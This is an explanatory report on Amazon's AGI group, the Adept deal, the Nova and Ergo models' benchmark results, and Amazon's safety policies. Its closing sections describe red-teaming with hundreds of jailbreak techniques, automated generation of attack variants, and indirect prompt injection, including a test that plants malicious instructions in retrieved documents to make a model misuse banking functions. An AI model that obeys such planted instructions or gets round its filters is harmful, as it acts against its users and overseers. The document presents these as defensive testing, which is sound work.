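# Amazon's AGI organization, the Nova models and the Adept deal

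## The AGI organization and the Adept deal, 2023 to 2026

Amazon set up a central group for building large AI models in 2023, called the artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization. The group developed the Nova family of models, which Amazon released from December 2024 on. It also took in most of the staff of Adept, a San Francisco startup, and Amazon later gave them a research lab. By the end of July 2026, the heads of both the group and the lab had left, and Amazon had announced the lab's closure and reportedly stopped developing most of the Nova line. One team, Frontier Model Research (FMR), was now responsible for building a top model. Amazon disclosed little, so the record is a mix of company statements and what unnamed people told reporters.

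A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains at great cost on broad data, such as text or images, and that customers use for many purposes. A large language model is a foundation model for text; ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. An agent is a system that uses such a model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps. A language model can write instructions for booking a rental car, while an agent can open the rental company's website, fill in the dates, read the error message if the form rejects one, and try again. Agents are hard to build because a mistake at an early step can spoil every later one.

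AGI usually means a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence across the board, but GeekWire pointed out in July 2026 that Amazon's AGI group had always focused on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Rohit Prasad, who ran the group until the end of 2025, objected in a GeekWire interview that December to talk of AGI as "some kind of a god power" and said he aimed to build general systems that customers could specialize. Eighteen months earlier, however, he had written to his staff about "our quest to achieving AGI", so the term was used inconsistently inside Amazon too.

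### Why Amazon built its own models

Prasad joined Amazon in 2013 and became known as head scientist of Alexa, the company's voice assistant. In mid-2023 he became senior vice president and head scientist for AGI, reporting directly to the chief executive, Andy Jassy. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, described the appointment as part of Amazon's scramble for a competitive language model after ChatGPT's release, partly to revive Alexa. Goldman also reported that almost all of the new group's leaders were former Alexa executives.

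The first detailed report of the group's work came that November. In *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*, Hu (2023) wrote for Reuters that Amazon was spending millions on a model with two trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That was twice the size then reported for OpenAI's GPT-4. Both the codename and the parameter count came from two unnamed people. According to the same people, in a passage of the article that OODA Loop reprinted, Amazon believed that having its own models would make Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud arm, more attractive to business customers, who wanted top models.

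When Amazon released Nova, it already had a stake in a top model. In the autumn of 2023 it had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the total had since reached $8 billion. AWS also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for using AI models from many companies. As Fortune (2024) noted that December, Nova competed with a company Amazon had invested in heavily.

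Jassy answered publicly that customers want a choice. When Nova launched, he said that Amazon's own software builders used Claude, Meta's Llama models and Mistral's models as well as Amazon's, and concluded that "there is never going to be one tool to rule the world". Fortune (2024) compared this with the way AWS sells its own databases and processors alongside those of other companies, and observed that Nova would probably be the cheapest option. Jassy later added an engineering reason, that a company which designs its own chips, data centers and models can tune each to the others.

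Amazon also has some cause to want a model it controls, though he did not give this as a reason. It holds only a minority share of Anthropic, and Google, a rival in cloud computing, is an investor too. Still, the in-house models never displaced Claude even within Amazon. By Goldman's account, Claude was answering some of the queries put to the new Alexa in late 2025.

### What Amazon took from Adept

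David Luan co-founded Adept in 2022, after running research and engineering at OpenAI and leading Google's work on large language models. The startup trained its own models for text and images and used them to build agents that operated programs on a user's computer in response to plain-language commands. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a recruiter who has the agent find candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

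Adept raised $350 million in a single funding round in March 2023, which reportedly valued the company at $1 billion, and about $414 million in total. It published some open-source models but never launched a successful commercial product, as Hu, Bensinger and Godoy wrote in *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). In the months before the Amazon deal, Adept also talked to other large companies. Meta considered a tie-up but decided against it, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

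On 28 June 2024 Adept announced that Luan and others were leaving for Amazon. The best source for the terms is Prasad's memo to his staff, which Amazon gave to reporters, though it is Amazon's account. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) drew on the memo the same day, and GeekWire printed it in full. Four other co-founders came with Luan: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Luan would lead a team called AGI Autonomy under Prasad and take over an existing Amazon team that worked on automating workflows. A few product designers went to Amazon's devices division.

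It is less clear how many people moved. Amazon said that about 20 employees stayed at Adept, while press accounts reported that about two thirds of the staff left. Together, those figures imply that Adept had roughly 60 employees, but GeekWire counted about 100 from LinkedIn profiles. Either the profiles were out of date or some employees went elsewhere. Zach Brock, previously Adept's head of engineering, became its chief executive.

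The licence covered Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) and "a few datasets". It was non-exclusive, so Adept could still use all of this and license it to others. Prasad expected the licence to speed up Amazon's plans for agents that automate office software.

Adept gave money as its reason. It wrote in its blog post that continuing to build both general-purpose models and a product for businesses "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising". It would now stop building general-purpose models and sell agents that ran on the models it already had. This is Adept's own account of its retreat, but it fits what outsiders could see: training costs were climbing, Adept had little to sell, and at least one possible partner had walked away.

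Neither company published a price, and the only detailed figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to Semafor. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, reported that Adept would receive about $25 million and that its investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in. Adept had recently been valued at more than twice that amount. Amazon did not pay the investors directly. Adept's founders did not want their backers to lose money, so they arranged the repayment using funds from Amazon, and some of Albergotti's sources said that Luan oversaw the process. If Amazon's money covered the whole repayment, the deal cost it more than $400 million before salaries.

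### Hiring a company without buying it

Amazon's deal with Adept was what the industry calls an acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Amazon took over no shares, so it did not take on Adept's assets and liabilities as it would have in an acquisition. Adept continued to exist with the same owners, a new chief executive and a fraction of its staff. Microsoft had set the pattern in March 2024, when it hired most of the people at the chatbot startup Inflection and, as Fortune (2024) reported, paid $650 million for a licence despite saying it had little interest in Inflection's products.

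The deal's form matters because companies planning a large acquisition in the United States must first notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, so that the agencies can examine the effect on competition and object in time. Job offers and a non-exclusive licence do not require this notice. If a company can obtain most of what is valuable in a competitor this way, it avoids the review.

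Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren, put this case to the two agencies in a letter on 11 July 2024 (Office of Senator Wyden, 2024). They called the Adept deal a "reverse acqui-hire", reserving "acqui-hire" for purchases that do go through review, and wrote that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company". They also saw a conflict of interest, because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and after the deal Adept no longer competed with Anthropic to build large general-purpose models.

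That last point is true, but Amazon may not have caused that outcome, since Adept said it could not comfortably fund the work and might have given it up anyway. The senators' argument about procedure is stronger. If Adept had sold itself outright to a large company, the agencies would probably have reviewed the sale before it closed, and could have judged for themselves whether the startup was failing.

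Amazon says it did not regard the deal as an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business or technology. Albergotti found this plausible. He argued that Amazon wanted only Adept's people, not its sales business or models, and could simply have hired them away with large bonuses. In his view, paying back the investors let the founders leave without damaging their relationships with venture capitalists. He added that the alternative, stopping engineers from working where they like, would hardly help innovation. The FTC's own statements lend this view some support. In 2023, the agency warned that large companies might lock up scarce AI engineers and stressed that talented people should be able to move freely.

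Prasad told staff in a memo that the licensed models, agent technology and data would speed up their work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon wanted only the people. Amazon evidently wanted to use the technology, and a licence was enough for that, though it may not have wanted to own it.

On 16 July 2024 Hu and colleagues reported, from one unnamed source, that the FTC had opened an informal inquiry into the deal, but cautioned that such inquiries often lead to no formal investigation. CNBC confirmed the inquiry through its own source, and Albergotti wrote two weeks later that the FTC had sent Amazon a list of questions. Amazon would not discuss the matter, and the FTC did not comment. No finding, lawsuit or settlement over Adept has come to light since. In February 2026 GeekWire said only that the FTC had "reportedly examined" the deal in 2024, so it remains unclear whether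 the commission was satisfied or lost interest.

Later in 2024 Amazon used the same method with Covariant, a startup that made AI models for robots, hiring its founders and licensing its software. The founders included Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, also from DeepLearning.AI, discussed the deal alongside Amazon's attempt to buy the robot-vacuum maker iRobot outright, which the two companies had abandoned earlier that year after European Union regulators raised antitrust objections. The timing does not prove that Amazon structured the Covariant deal to avoid regulators, but the iRobot case shows that antitrust objections could derail an ordinary acquisition. By 2026 some journalists no longer distinguished these deals from acquisitions and wrote that Amazon had acquired Adept and Covariant.

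### The San Francisco lab

In December 2024, days after the Nova launch, Luan and Abbeel announced the AGI SF Lab, a new lab for the Adept team. In a post on Amazon's research site, they said they aimed to build agents that act "in the digital and physical worlds" and use the tools people use, such as computers, web browsers and code interpreters. They planned to combine language models with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a score. They wanted the agents to learn from human feedback, correct course partway through a task and infer the user's goals. They planned to hire a few dozen people and keep the team small so that each researcher would have more computing power. They promised every team in the lab a "long-term commitment to pursue high-risk, high-payoff research".

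The lab's first major release was Nova Act, an agent that works in web browsers. Amazon introduced it in March 2025 and made it generally available to AWS customers that December. Before the launch, Luan told GeekWire that he saw agents as "the last missing piece" on the way to general intelligence. His ambition was much larger than that of Prasad, who worked in the same organization and spoke of systems that businesses can specialize.

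Most of Adept's founders did not stay at Amazon long. Elsen left four months after the deal, before the lab opened, and joined the data company Databricks. Odena and Nye left for Meta after about a year. In February 2026 Luan announced on LinkedIn that he was also leaving, "to cook up something new". He wrote that with AGI so close, he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities. Amazon declined to comment further. GeekWire reported, based on LinkedIn profiles, that Szot was the only one of the five co-founders still at Amazon twenty months after the deal.

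Those departures complicate the antitrust argument. The FTC warned in 2023 that large companies might lock up scarce AI engineers, but more than a dozen of the people hired from Adept had left Amazon by July 2026. Luan claimed in his farewell that Adept's people and technology "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". He had reason to put it that strongly, since he was leaving to start something new, but at least three of the founders had left Amazon with their skills. The deal did end Adept's attempt to build frontier models as an independent company.

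### Reorganization, cuts and the end of most of Nova

The leadership changes had begun two months before Luan left. In a memo to employees on 17 December 2025, which Amazon published, Jassy said that Peter DeSantis would lead a new organization combining the AGI group with chip design and quantum computing. DeSantis had spent 27 years at the company, much of it building AWS. Jassy put Abbeel in charge of the "frontier model research team", which Jassy described as building the base model. He also wrote that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year.

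Jassy credited Prasad with twelve foundation models in use by tens of thousands of companies. Both figures are Amazon's, and the second doesn't measure how heavily those companies used Nova. Goldman pointed to two years of press reports that Amazon's work on Alexa and AGI was struggling, some based on leaked documents and interviews with more than a dozen employees. She also found the timing surprising, because Prasad had presented the second generation of Nova on stage only two weeks earlier. The record doesn't establish whether he chose to leave or was forced out.

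On 22 July 2026 Amazon cut jobs in the AGI organization. *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (Bensinger, 2026) reports the company's confirmation but not the number of jobs cut. Employees wrote on online forums that some of the cuts were in two units, AGI data services and AGI information. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) gives the fullest version of Amazon's explanation. A spokesperson told Millward that large models remained among the most important things Amazon was working on, but that the field was moving fast and "we're sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers".

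The same week, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon was closing the San Francisco lab after nineteen months, and a spokesperson confirmed the closure to GeekWire. The Information also reported that the lab had about 80 people at its peak and that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left. Nova Act stayed on sale, and Amazon said that its frontier model research would continue under Abbeel.

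Six days after the job cuts, on 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon was also winding down most of Nova. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* attributes the story to people familiar with the matter, so it is less certain than the closure of the lab, which Amazon confirmed. The affected models included the high-end Premier and Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. According to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, Amazon would keep them online for existing customers but stop developing them. Their staff and computing power would go to FMR. FMR appears to be the team that Jassy had handed to Abbeel in December, now with first claim on resources, although several reports described it as new.

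In the press, Constantin (2026) called the wind-down a retreat and wrote in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon had "quit a race it never led". Wilkins (2026) was more critical still in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*.

Amazon's phrase, "sharpening our focus", and the journalists' word, "quit", describe much the same events. In both accounts, Amazon gave up several lines of work and put the resources into one, and even in Wilkins's account the money went to Abbeel's project. The accounts differ over why. Amazon's phrase implies that the abandoned work was merely less important, which is hard to believe of Premier and Omni, models Amazon had sold as the top of its range, or of a lab it had founded to make long-term bets. A company satisfied with its high-end models does not usually stop developing them. But "quit" is wrong if the race is to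 build frontier models, because Amazon kept the team responsible for building them and gave it more resources. The evidence fits a company that had spread itself over too many models, had not caught up with the leaders, and chose to make one larger attempt.

Constantin reported that the new flagship was due at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. FMR released Ergo on 1 December 2026. The model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify them.

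## The Nova models, Nova Act and Ergo: what the benchmarks show

Amazon released the first five Nova models in December 2024, and for two years it presented each new generation largely through benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare models. Amazon usually chose the tests and the rival models, and ran many of the tests itself, so it matters which scores came from outside the company.

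### The first Nova models

Three of the five models, Micro, Lite and Pro, write text. Micro accepts only text, while Lite and Pro also accept images, documents and video. Micro can take in 128,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the other two can take in 300,000. Canvas makes still images and Reel makes six-second videos, both from a written prompt and an optional reference image. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it, guided by the prompt, until an image or video is left.

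Amazon's own businesses had asked for some of this. Prasad told Fortune at the launch that the advertising unit needed to generate videos and that Prime Video wanted recaps of whole seasons. As far as he knew, Anthropic had no model that could generate video.

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) outlines a standard training method. The text models first learned from a large mixture of text and other media in more than 200 languages, then from examples of instructions paired with good responses. Amazon also collected people's preferences between responses, trained a separate model to predict them, and adjusted Nova toward responses that people would prefer. The outline omits much of what an outsider would need to judge the work, including the number of parameters, the amount of data and the names of the datasets. Amazon said only that the data came from licensed, proprietary,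 open-source and publicly available sources.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, in its *Amazon Transparency Report*, gave Amazon a score of zero for explaining how users learn that their data goes into training. Amazon had answered that it does not train on what customers send through Bedrock but may use conversations on its Nova website to develop its models.

On the text tests, Amazon compared Nova Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Nova Pro scored 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 89.3% for Claude and 88.7% for GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 46.9% against Claude's 58.0%. It narrowly came first on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple instructions such as using a keyword three times, with 92.1% against Gemini's 91.7%.

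Small gaps like that one mean little. For tests marked right or wrong, Amazon calculated a 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. HumanEval, a Python programming test, has 164 problems, so Pro's 89.0% has a margin of 4.8 points, and Claude's 93.7% is not clearly better. The GPQA gap is harder to attribute to chance. Pro was a respectable model that cost little to run, but Amazon's own tables show that it trailed the best models of the day on hard questions.

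### Premier and Nova 2

Premier followed in April 2025. It could take in a million tokens, enough for a 90-minute video. Amazon offered it partly for distillation, in which a small model trains on a large model's answers to many prompts until it imitates the large model on that kind of work. Customers could use Premier on Bedrock to distill their own versions of Pro, Lite or Micro, which would keep much of Premier's accuracy on a narrow task but run faster and cost less.

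Premier was less impressive as a model in its own right. Amazon (2025) reported in *Amazon Nova Premier* that it scored 42.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%. On the hardest subset of GPQA, Premier scored 57.1% and Claude scored 68.0%. Amazon also made the comparison easier for Premier by using Claude 3.7 with its "thinking" mode switched off. In thinking mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes longer but usually helps with hard problems.

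Nova 2, released in December 2025, added a reasoning mode to Amazon's models. Users of Lite, Pro and Omni could turn reasoning off or set it to low, medium or high. The effect was largest in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Amazon reported in *Amazon Nova 2* that Nova 2 Pro scored 92.3%, up from 17.3% for Premier. Even the small model, Nova 2 Lite, surpassed Premier at multi-step work, at a seventh of the cost by Amazon's account. Omni could produce images as well as text, and a fourth model, Sonic, held spoken conversations.

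Amazon wrote that Nova 2 Pro "matches or exceeds" Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview "across broad benchmarks". *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nova 2 Pro equaled or beat Claude on 10 of 16 tests, Gemini on 8 of 16 and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. Software engineering was a weak spot. Amazon's highlights include a score of 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which Nova 2 Pro reached with extra computing during the test. Without it, the model scored 61.5%. Claude's comparable scores were 82.0% with extra computing and 77.2% without.

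Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave a clearer ranking with an index that combines ten benchmarks. According to *Amazon Steps Forward*, Premier scored 32, Nova 2 Pro scored 42 without reasoning and 62 with medium reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 73. Amazon had nearly doubled its score in about seven months but still trailed by 11 points at the settings tested. The gap may have been smaller at Nova 2 Pro's high reasoning setting, which Artificial Analysis had not yet tested.

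### Nova Act and what came from Adept

Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. Developers use it to build agents that navigate websites, fill in forms and extract data. They can write the instructions in ordinary language or Python. AWS also lists operating user interfaces as a use of the standard Nova 2 Lite.

A browser agent of this kind works in a loop. The model receives a screenshot of the page, the user's request and a record of its actions so far. It picks an element on the page, such as a date field, and whether to click, type or select. Software carries out the action in the browser, and the model receives a screenshot of the changed page. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete.

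Amazon tested its general models on parts of this loop from the start. GroundUI-1K measures whether a model can point to the right spot on a screenshot. By Amazon's measurement, Nova Pro did this 81.4% of the time in December 2024, against 16.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows only that Nova Pro was better at giving coordinates, which a model can be bad at even if it understands the page well. The lead did not last. Four months later, on a similar test called ScreenSpot, Amazon measured Nova Premier at 91.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 90.0% for text elements.

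Pointing is also easier than completing a whole task. In MM-Mind2Web, a step counts as correct only if the model chooses the right element, action and value to enter, and the first Nova Lite got 60.7% of steps right. At that rate, an agent would finish a five-step task about 8% of the time if each step were independent and it couldn't recover from errors. Real agents can notice an error and try again, so this figure is too low as a forecast. Reliability is still the hard problem for a product like Nova Act, because without recovery an agent needs about 99% accuracy per step to complete 90% of ten-step tasks. The general Nova models' scores don't show whether Nova Act reaches that level, because Nova Act uses a custom model and these tests cover only single steps.

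It is hard to establish how much of Nova Act is Adept's technology. The lab that built it was set up by Amazon for the Adept team, and it serves the same purpose as Adept's own product. But its underlying model comes from Amazon's Nova line, not from Adept's family of models. The agent software and datasets that Amazon licensed from Adept could have gone into Nova Act or into Nova itself, but outsiders cannot tell because Amazon described Nova's training data only by category.

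### Ergo and the choice of test

In June 2026, half a year after Nova 2, Amazon stopped presenting its models as equal to the best. Peter DeSantis, who by then ran the combined AI and chip organization, told CNBC that the models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads". Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that DeSantis hoped to be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". His admission fits the independent scores better than the Nova 2 report's claims do. It came six weeks before reports that Amazon was winding down most of Nova.

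Amazon built Ergo, released that December, for programming and long office tasks. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, splits a model into many smaller networks and activates only a few for each token, which lowers the running cost. According to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), a product listing, the model handles only text, so it could not read the screenshots that browser agents like those above depend on.

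Amazon (2026) published scores on twelve tests in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*. Seven appear below, alongside scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, and two closed models from Anthropic. An asterisk marks a score Amazon took from an independently run leaderboard; the others are from Amazon's own runs. All scores are percentages or points except those on Briefcase-AA, which uses a rating like the one for chess players.

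| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private, very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3* | 69.9* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2* | 65.2* |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0* | 73.3* | 69.5* | 76.4* |
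| Briefcase-AA | 1615* | 1672* | 1797* | 1783* |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but loses to it by almost 20 points on Amazon's private coding tasks. Opus solves about three times as many of the very long private tasks as Ergo does.

There are good reasons to give DeepSWE less weight. It barely separates strong models. In Amazon's runs, GPT-5.5 scored 69.2% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 71.2%, although the same two models scored 7.3% and 44.9% on the very long tasks. Ergo's 2.9-point lead over Opus may also be chance. Amazon's table for Ergo has no margins of error, but if the formula from the first Nova report is extended to the difference between two independent scores, a test would need about 1,800 tasks before a gap of that size could be distinguished from chance. Ergo also leads Opus on only one other test of the twelve, AutomationBench-AA,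 by half a point.

Amazon's charts show Ergo in second place on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but they leave out Fable 5.2, which appears in the full table further down the page. With Fable 5.2 included, Ergo is third on both.

The private tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon calls them its most objective measure because it kept their data out of training, which helps prevent a model from memorizing the answers. But Ergo could still have an advantage, since its developers know Amazon's style of work and may have trained it on similar problems. The comparison with Kimi is somewhat suspicious because Ergo wins on all three of Amazon's private tests but only one of the nine public ones. The comparison with Opus is more trustworthy because Ergo does much worse than Opus in Amazon's own testing.

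The table supports the narrower claims. Ergo ranks first or second among open-weight models on all seven coding tests, and first among American open-weight models. It also beats the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on each of the private tests.

### Speed, cost and outside results

Amazon says that Ergo is "50% faster" than Kimi. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes per task on AI SWE and Kimi averaged 21.7, which makes Ergo 1.52 times as fast. The claim is correct, but a customer would wait only about a third less time. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, reported a stronger claim from Amazon, that Ergo is "twice as fast as comparable models", which the times for Kimi do not support.

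Ergo costs slightly less per task than Kimi, at $1.41 against $1.58, and far less than Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) quotes AWS's figures of about 3.5 times Opus's speed at a tenth of the cost, and advises buyers to count retries and human review as well. As a rough correction, dividing the cost per task by the share of tasks solved gives about $2.16 per solved task for Ergo, $2.70 for Kimi and $17 for Opus. Ergo's lower pass rate therefore offsets only a little of its price advantage over Opus, provided that checking the results is cheap. The time an engineer spends finding which third of the work is wrong could easily cost more than the model.

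Little independent evidence on Ergo was available in the first week. Ergo ranked second among open-weight models, behind Kimi, on both AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA, the only two tests in Amazon's table whose scores all come from outside the company. Both are in Artificial Analysis' current index, as are Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its science counterpart, but Amazon ran Ergo on those two itself. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists five more tests in the index that Amazon's table omits, including AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond.

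EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported a less favorable result on 4 December. The Agent Arena Index, which draws on users' experience and completed tasks across millions of sessions, placed Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall. Ergo led the next American open model by only four points, and three days is a short time to collect data on a new model. The index did support Amazon on price, putting Ergo's median cost at $0.28 per task, about 40% below the previous cheapest open model.

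Ergo's open weights should improve the evidence, because anyone with enough hardware can now repeat Amazon's runs on the public tests, though not those on the private tasks.

At re:Invent, DeSantis conceded that Ergo was slightly behind the newest closed models but called it "close", Gillin reported. That description is fair for office automation and DeepSWE. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri was less enthusiastic, telling Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon in the model game "but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". In June, DeSantis had said the weakness was in the largest and most demanding workloads, and Ergo still trails Opus 5.5 by 40 points on Amazon's test of very long tasks.

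## The responsible AI rules Amazon set for its models

Amazon wrote rules about what its models should not do and when a model is too dangerous to release. A general policy, published with the first Nova models in December 2024, deals with everyday faults such as insults, bias and wrong answers. The Frontier Model Safety Framework (the Framework) of February 2025 deals with a few abilities that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or break into computer systems. The documents are better evidence of what Amazon promised than of what it did, because outsiders could check only some of its actions.

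### Eight aims for every model

The day after announcing Nova, Amazon listed eight "dimensions" of responsible AI. The examples in the table come mostly from AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a guide for customers who use that model.

| Dimension | What Amazon aims for | Example from Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | Obtain, use and protect data and models properly | The model should not answer requests for private information |
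| Safety | Deter misuse and harmful output | It should refuse to explain how to make a bomb |
| Fairness | Give different groups results of equal quality | It should not produce stereotypes |
| Veracity and robustness | Be correct even when the input is odd or hostile | Small changes of wording should not change a correct answer |
| Explainability | Make outputs understandable | Answers based on a web search come with citations |
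| Controllability | Provide ways to monitor and steer the model | Amazon adjusts behavior through training data and filters |
| Governance | Spread good practice to developers and customers alike | Responsible AI specialists review the design, and customers test their own applications |
| Transparency | Let people make informed choices about using AI | AWS publishes a guide to the model's uses and limits |

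Amazon does not always move toward these aims. Nova Premier showed users its intermediate reasoning if they asked, and Stanford CRFM credited Amazon for that. Nova 2 Lite hides the text of its extended reasoning, although customers pay for the reasoning. AWS advises customers who need to audit the model to consider this limitation.

### From training data to release

The review begins with the training data. Amazon tries to remove material that could lead to unsafe behavior, and it also removes duplicates and some personal information. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon a point for naming its processing steps but none for explaining how they work.

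Amazon also uses the later stages of Nova's training to make the model safer. The first of these, supervised fine-tuning, trains Nova on example responses, such as a polite refusal of a dangerous request. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it on people's preferences. For this stage, Amazon added a separate model that scores responses specifically for responsible AI. Amazon trained this scoring model on examples it had labeled for all eight dimensions.

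Amazon tests its models for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, because a model could avoid producing anything harmful by refusing every request. It also uses red teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. For the first Nova models, Amazon collected more than 300 attack techniques and tried them alone and in combination, in several languages and with text, images and video. Some techniques disguised the purpose of a request that the model had already refused. Amazon automated part of this work by having a language model write variations on prompts that people had found to cause trouble. The variations that succeeded became the starting points for the next round.

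Amazon added past attacks to its internal tests and also trained its models on examples from earlier evaluations. This helps keep old faults from returning, but a high score on such tests is weak evidence of how the models would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet.

When a customer uses Nova, one runtime filter checks the prompt for malicious requests and attempts to get around the model's training, and a separate one checks the response before the customer receives it. Updating a filter is Amazon's quickest response to a new attack because it takes less time than retraining a model. Nova 2 Lite supports over 200 languages, but AWS intends the model's safeguards for only the 15 it optimized the model for.

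AWS reports that Nova 2 Lite responded safely to over 98% of 6,400 prompts written to draw out harmful content, and that the model with its safeguards responded safely to over 95% of another 8,500. This means fewer than 128 unsafe responses in the first set and fewer than 425 in the second. The failure rate in ordinary use should be far lower, since few customers write such prompts, but a determined attacker can keep trying. Both sets are Amazon's own, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the prompts were.

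As an additional safeguard, Canvas and Reel mark their images and videos with an invisible watermark that software can detect later, though Nova's text has no watermark. Amazon designed the image watermark to survive resizing, rotation and color inversion, and put the video watermark in every frame to survive compression. Canvas also attaches metadata about each image's origin, in a format from an industry coalition.

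The last step is the service card, the customer guide from which most of the table's examples come. AWS (2024) announced the first Nova cards as a single place to find a model's intended uses, limitations and design choices. The Nova 2 Lite card warns against relying on the model for medical, legal or financial advice. It also says customers must test the model on their own data, arrange human oversight where the model affects important decisions, and test it again if they retrain it. Leaving this work to customers is reasonable up to a point, since AWS cannot foresee every use, but AWS gives them little information about some of the eight dimensions. For example, the card gives no score for robustness, though it describes a strict measure that counts an answer as correct only if the model also answers every reworded version of the question correctly.

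### Risks particular to agents

An agent that misunderstands a request may act on its mistake, for instance by paying the wrong person, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Agents also face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent has to read for its task, and the agent follows them as if the user had written them.

Amazon recognized these risks before it released Nova Act. It considered "unauthorized actions" among other risks when it tested the first Nova models. It also published a test, LLM-PIEval, that plants malicious instructions in documents a model retrieves while answering a harmless question. The instructions are meant to make the model misuse sensitive functions, such as those for banking.

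The card for the standard Nova 2 Lite, the basis of Nova Act's custom model, leaves much of the defense to customers. It says they should filter any "uncontrolled content" their agent reads, and it recommends AWS products for filtering, running agents securely and monitoring them. AWS filters the results from Nova's built-in web search, but a browser agent also opens pages that never pass through that search tool. The card doesn't report how often Nova 2 Lite resists injected instructions or takes actions it shouldn't, although a customer building an agent would need to know both.

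### The Framework's three thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish rules for handling severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Framework is Amazon's response to those commitments. METR, a nonprofit that specializes in testing AI models, gave Amazon feedback while it was writing the document. Amazon set one critical capability threshold in each of three areas:

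- The model could coach someone without expertise through making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and do so reliably.
- The model could enable a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to discover valuable new security flaws and automate attacks that exploit them.
- The model could replace human AI researchers and fully automate the work of building and deploying new models that pose severe risks.

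For weapons and hacking, Amazon counts only "material uplift", meaning substantial help beyond what people can already get from public research and tools such as internet search. One way to measure it is an uplift study, a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Amazon also uses benchmarks and expert red teaming.

Testing has two stages. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most the model can do, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it if someone finds a way around the refusal. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon cannot deploy it until the company has added safeguards. A safeguards evaluation then checks whether they work well enough, for example by preventing malicious users from reliably accessing the dangerous capability.

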